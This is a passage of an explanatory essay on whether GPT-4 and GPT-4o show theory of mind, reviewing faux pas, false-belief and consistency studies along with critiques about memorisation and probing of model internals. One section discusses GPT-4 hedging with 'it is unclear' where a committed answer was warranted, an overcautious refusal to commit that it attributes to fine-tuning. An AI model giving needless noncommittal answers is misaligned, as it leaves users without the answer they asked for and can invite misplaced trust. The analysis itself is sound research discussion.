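All these explanations assume that GPT-4 should have answered "no". Strachan and colleagues qualify this, calling its replies incorrect "at least when compared against human responses". "It is unclear" could be the better answer by the standard OpenAI used against closed-domain hallucinations, because it adds nothing to the text. OpenAI and the scorers of the faux pas test may therefore have been rewarding opposite behaviour.

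How much caution is reasonable depends on the cost of being wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose the share of people who answered "no" is also the probability that "no" is right. For the curtains story, that share was 92.16%. By the earlier formula, hedging is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs more than

0.9216 / 0.0784 ≈ 11.8

times what a right answer gains. For the more ambiguous story about Uncle Tom and the apple pie, the figure is only about 3.6. A witness in court might well face costs like these, but someone answering questions about a short story does not.

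Hedging has drawbacks. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a conversation partner who never commits may annoy people, though it may also make them curious. OpenAI's early studies also pointed to a risk that users may come to trust a model because it seems careful and then rely on it too much, so hedging meant to prevent overreliance could increase it.

Literal reading cannot fully justify GPT-4's answers either, since the model went beyond the text on the other tests. Someone who asks whether a friend meant to be hurtful usually knows that nobody has stated the answer, and wants to know what is likely. GPT-4's reply about Lisa was true but left this out. "Probably not, or she would hardly have told Jill to replace them" would have answered the question and stayed faithful to the story.

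## What a human-level score shows about how the answer is produced

On most of the tests, GPT-4 committed to an answer and scored as well as people or better. Strachan and colleagues conclude only that the models' behaviour is "consistent with the outputs of mentalistic inference in humans", meaning that the answers resemble those people reach by reasoning about minds. They leave open how GPT-4 produced its answers.

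### How others read the result

The referee who had blamed safety fine-tuning for the faux pas score wanted a bolder claim. In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, this referee called the first abstract "surprisingly lukewarm" and said the experiments "conclusively demonstrate theory of mind capabilities at human level for GPT-4". The researchers agreed that GPT-4 had passed tests validated on people and that caution explained its faux pas score. They rewrote the abstract to emphasise both points, but still described only behaviour.

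Cristina Becchio, one of the study's two corresponding authors, was more guarded in public. On the day the study was published, she warned in MIT Technology Review's *AI models can outperform humans in tests to identify mental states* that people naturally attribute minds to things that have none, and might do so with language models. James Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that nobody has a method for testing whether theory of mind exists as an inner quality. Tests for people assume that everyone has it to some degree.

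Some headlines were less careful. The print version of the IEEE Spectrum article was titled "AI Bests Humans in Theory of Mind Tests", and Dolan's (2024) report for the website PsyPost was headlined *Stunning AI discovery*. But the magazine articles quoted several sceptics. The linguist Emily Bender asked why it matters whether a text-processing system gives answers like people's, and what that could reveal about its internal workings. She also objected to the phrase "species-fair comparison", which remained in the published paper although the researchers had told a referee that they had removed anthropomorphic terms.

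Natalie Shapira, who led two of the earlier critical studies, pointed out that paid online participants don't always do their best. Careless participants would make GPT-4's lead over people look larger than it is, but they would not affect how GPT-4 found its answers.

A member of the research team told MIT Technology Review that the models were not showing human theory of mind, but that there was "a competence here for arriving at mentalistic inferences". The second claim goes further than the abstract because it is about what the models can do internally, and matching people's answers is not enough to establish that.

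### Right answers from memory

The theory-of-mind referee used multiplication to illustrate the problem. If a child correctly answers that 241 × 3,728 is 898,448, the child can probably multiply, because few children will have seen that calculation before. A machine whose training text contains the calculation and its answer 10,000 times can give the same answer without multiplying. If it then gets 361 × 1,261 wrong, it probably recalled the first answer.

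The researchers had defended the published tests as a reliable benchmark because psychologists had validated them. The referee replied that the Sally and Anne story is a great test for four-year-olds, who have not read thousands of copies of it. The test's validity depends on who takes it, so evidence that it works with children does not carry over to a model trained on the psychology literature.

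In their final reply, the researchers pointed to the unpublished irony items, the novel items, the altered false belief stories and the new versions of the faux pas test.

The irony items are good evidence against the worry that GPT-4 was repeating stored text. The novel items for false belief and faux pas are weaker evidence, as Strachan and colleagues concede, because those tests have a fixed structure. Every faux pas story had the same answer to the belief question, so a model could answer it correctly even for a new story without working out what the character believed.

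GPT-4 had mixed results on the altered stories, which are closest to the referee's second sum. It failed most of the altered false belief stories, including one that people passed, but it responded to the changed remarks in the belief likelihood test. Memorised answers could explain its perfect score on the standard false belief task. They do not explain the belief likelihood results well, because the team wrote those stories itself and the right answer changed with the remark.

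Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, checked directly for memorised tests. They gave six theory-of-mind tests to GPT-3 models, the generation before GPT-3.5. They found no sign that the five existing sets of items, including the strange stories, were in the training data. The best GPT-3 model still scored 83% on the strange stories, not significantly below the human score of 86%. A model can therefore apparently do well on this test without having memorised it. However, the check did not cover GPT-4, and a model may have learned a familiar type of plot from other texts.

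A better design would vary how much the new items differ from the old ones. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues did this in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, their comparison of 11 models with children. If a model relies on memory, its scores should fall as the stories become less like the published versions.

New items may also not stay new, because a company can update a closed model on the questions that people use to test it. Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away". They compare it to a machine that looks up multiplication answers in a table. Each time the machine gets one wrong, someone adds the correct answer to the table, so its score rises although it still cannot multiply. They recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed. LLaMA2 has this advantage over the GPT models.

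### The same answer by a different method

Even without memorisation, two respondents can reach the same answer in different ways. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the dispute about theory of mind in language models comes from confusing the answer with the method. They describe theory of mind as a function f that takes an observed action A and gives a mental state M:

f(A) = M for a person, and f′(A) = M′ for a model

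In the curtains story, A is Lisa's remark and M is her not knowing that the curtains were new. A model might give the same answer as people (M′ = M), and it might also use the same computation (f′ = f). A test score is direct evidence only about the answer. Hu and colleagues observe that researchers who make positive claims about language models mostly rely on matching answers, while those who make negative claims mostly use altered stories to argue that the computation is different. Both groups can be right, because a model can reach the same answers as people through a different computation.

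A still stronger claim is that the computation is a theory in the full sense, a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions that can also be used to infer beliefs and desires from actions. A person using such a theory would reason that Lisa probably wouldn't have insulted the curtains if she had known that Jill had just bought them.

Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. Hu and colleagues mention that people may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place and simulate what they would do, or link visible cues directly to mental states. This disagreement makes it hard to say that a model's method is unlike a human one. If people sometimes use cues, a model that associates tactless remarks with ignorance may be doing part of what they do. Even a lookup table can resemble a human method, because people answer some multiplications from memory.

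Hu and colleagues use a robot to show that passing a test doesn't always demonstrate the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists sometimes put a red dot on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot's success wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for everyone, because the robot and the animal can pass in different ways.

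Kosinski had offered a similar choice in 2023: either theory of mind had emerged in language models, or the classic tasks do not measure it in people. The robot shows a third possibility. But nobody programmed GPT-4 to pass these tests, and no rule as simple as the robot's would produce good explanations of a dozen different strange stories. The analogy fits the false-belief test better, since always naming the place where the character left the object gives a perfect score. LLaMA2 is a real example of the same problem on the faux pas test, where it outscored people but did not reliably respond to signs that a speaker knew something.

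Jones and colleagues compared more than the scores of people and language models. On their false belief stories, their best GPT-3 model answered 74% correctly and people 83%. They then used the model's probabilities to predict people's answers, and the predictions improved by a wide margin when they added what the character knew. People were therefore using information about the character's knowledge that the model's probabilities did not capture. Applying this method to GPT-4 would require stories on which people and GPT-4 give more varied answers than they did on the standard task.

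### Checking GPT-4o's answers against each other

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested a later OpenAI model for the strongest kind of theory of mind. If a model has a single theory of how mental states cause actions, its predictions of what someone will do should agree with its inferences about what that person thinks. The theory doesn't have to be human-like, so a model with odd but coherent ideas about people could pass.

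In their first setting, ContainerWorld, a character such as Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers wrote 243 prompts, one for every combination of beliefs (9), desires (3) and actual contents (9). Each prompt ended with the question of which container Jason would open, and the researchers recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

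They compared these probabilities with a rule-based model of human reasoning and with five simpler models that left out part of it. Under the human-like rules, the walk is worthwhile only if Jason believes the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. That is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so the rules predict the box about 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed best with the human-like model, and better than with one that always chose the box.

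The second setting, MovieWorld, replaces the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has to wait instead of walk. GPT-4o's predictions were again closest to the human-like model, but the match was weaker. The researchers calculated how well its answers in one setting predicted its answers to the corresponding questions in the other. They also reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the character's action and asking about beliefs, desires or both.

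| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The settings are not quite logically equivalent, although Muchovej and colleagues consider them so and therefore expected correlations close to 1 from a model with an abstract theory of mind. Jason can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit and ignore the oranges, but someone who hates romance can't skip half of an action-romance. That person might sensibly wait for a pure action film, although Jason would never cross the room in the matching situation. This difference affects 2 of the 27 combinations. Someone who followed the human-like rules with this one exception would choose the distant option in 4 combinations with fruit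 and 6 with films, giving a correlation of about 0.78 between the two sets of choices. GPT-4o's 0.48 is well below that, but the study includes no human answers to show what people would score.

The last experiment compared GPT-4o's predictions and inferences within each setting. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer if its own predictions were right. In an invented example, Jason believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. GPT-4o gives him a 90% chance of walking to the basket if he likes only apples, 15% if he likes both fruits and 5% if he likes only oranges. If all three tastes are equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, the probability that he likes only apples is

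0.90 / (0.90 + 0.15 + 0.05) ≈ 0.82

If GPT-4o gives a probability of 40% when someone asks it directly what Jason likes, its inference conflicts with its own predictions.

A second, more lenient check did not assume Bayes' rule. The researchers put the mental state GPT-4o had inferred to explain an action into a prediction prompt, then checked whether GPT-4o predicted that action. On both checks and in both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect result they expected. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", which is a stronger claim than saying that they do not match perfectly.

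A perfect result may also have been impossible on the generous check. The researchers' list of questions about desires combines every pair of beliefs with each action. If Jason believes that both containers hold only apples, no taste in fruit explains why he would cross the room. The same problem arises for five of the nine pairs of beliefs when he chooses the basket. If the researchers scored those cases, even a respondent that followed their human-like rules exactly would have failed some of them.

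### What this implies about GPT-4 in 2023

Muchovej and colleagues' results do not show that the GPT-4 in Strachan's study lacked a consistent theory of mind. They tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other language models to do similarly but did not test any. They also measured the probabilities of short, structured answers, whereas GPT-4 could write out an explanation. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs, which matter most for the false belief and faux pas tests, were the most stable across the two settings.

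The study does show how a good score on one task can mislead. After the first experiment alone, the researchers would have reported that GPT-4o predicts actions much as people do. Strachan's battery has no such check, because each test covers only one direction of inference. The false belief test describes what a character saw and requires a prediction of an action, while the faux pas test gives a remark and requires an inference about what the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 what Lisa would have said if she had known that the curtains were new. If it had predicted the same insult either way, its inference that she did not know would have had little to do with her remark.

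Other behavioural experiments can give clues about how models produce their answers. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) required models to act strategically on what they and others knew instead of describing it. Making the tasks more mentally demanding affected how well the models reasoned about others. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that the models hold information about mental states in something like a limited working memory. A respondent that recognised a familiar story and recalled the answer would have less need for such a memory.

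### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activity as it answers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found that the internal representations of language models contained information about whether a character's belief was true or false. Jones and colleagues write that claiming that a language model has theory of mind probably requires this kind of mechanistic evidence, as well as test results and theory.

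Such evidence could help answer a question the likelihood test left open. When GPT-4 said it was unclear whether Lisa knew, it may already have worked out that she probably did not, or it may never have compared the explanations. A researcher could look for an internal signal that distinguishes speakers who know something from those who do not, and check whether it is present when the model answers the original question. If the signal appeared only after the question about likelihood, excessive caution about a conclusion already reached would not explain the model's original answer.

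Finding the signal would not be enough, because a model can contain information that it does not use. The researcher would also have to change the signal and see whether the answer changed with it. Outsiders could run this experiment on LLaMA2, whose weights are public, using Amanda's remarks at the reunion. They could check whether her question about Michael's poetry produces any internal signal that she recognises him, even though LLaMA2's answers barely reflected this. Only OpenAI can run the experiment on GPT-4. Strachan and colleagues end their article by calling for open access to models' parameters and training data, partly to make such experiments possible.

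Hu and colleagues warn that looking inside a model still requires a definition of theory of mind, because someone has to decide which patterns of activity count as a belief. They suggest using existing theories of human reasoning as a guide and checking whether a model has separate representations of beliefs, desires and goals and combines them to explain what someone does. For the curtains story, that would mean finding a representation of what Lisa knew, another of whether she wanted to hurt Jill, and evidence that the model used both to interpret her remark.
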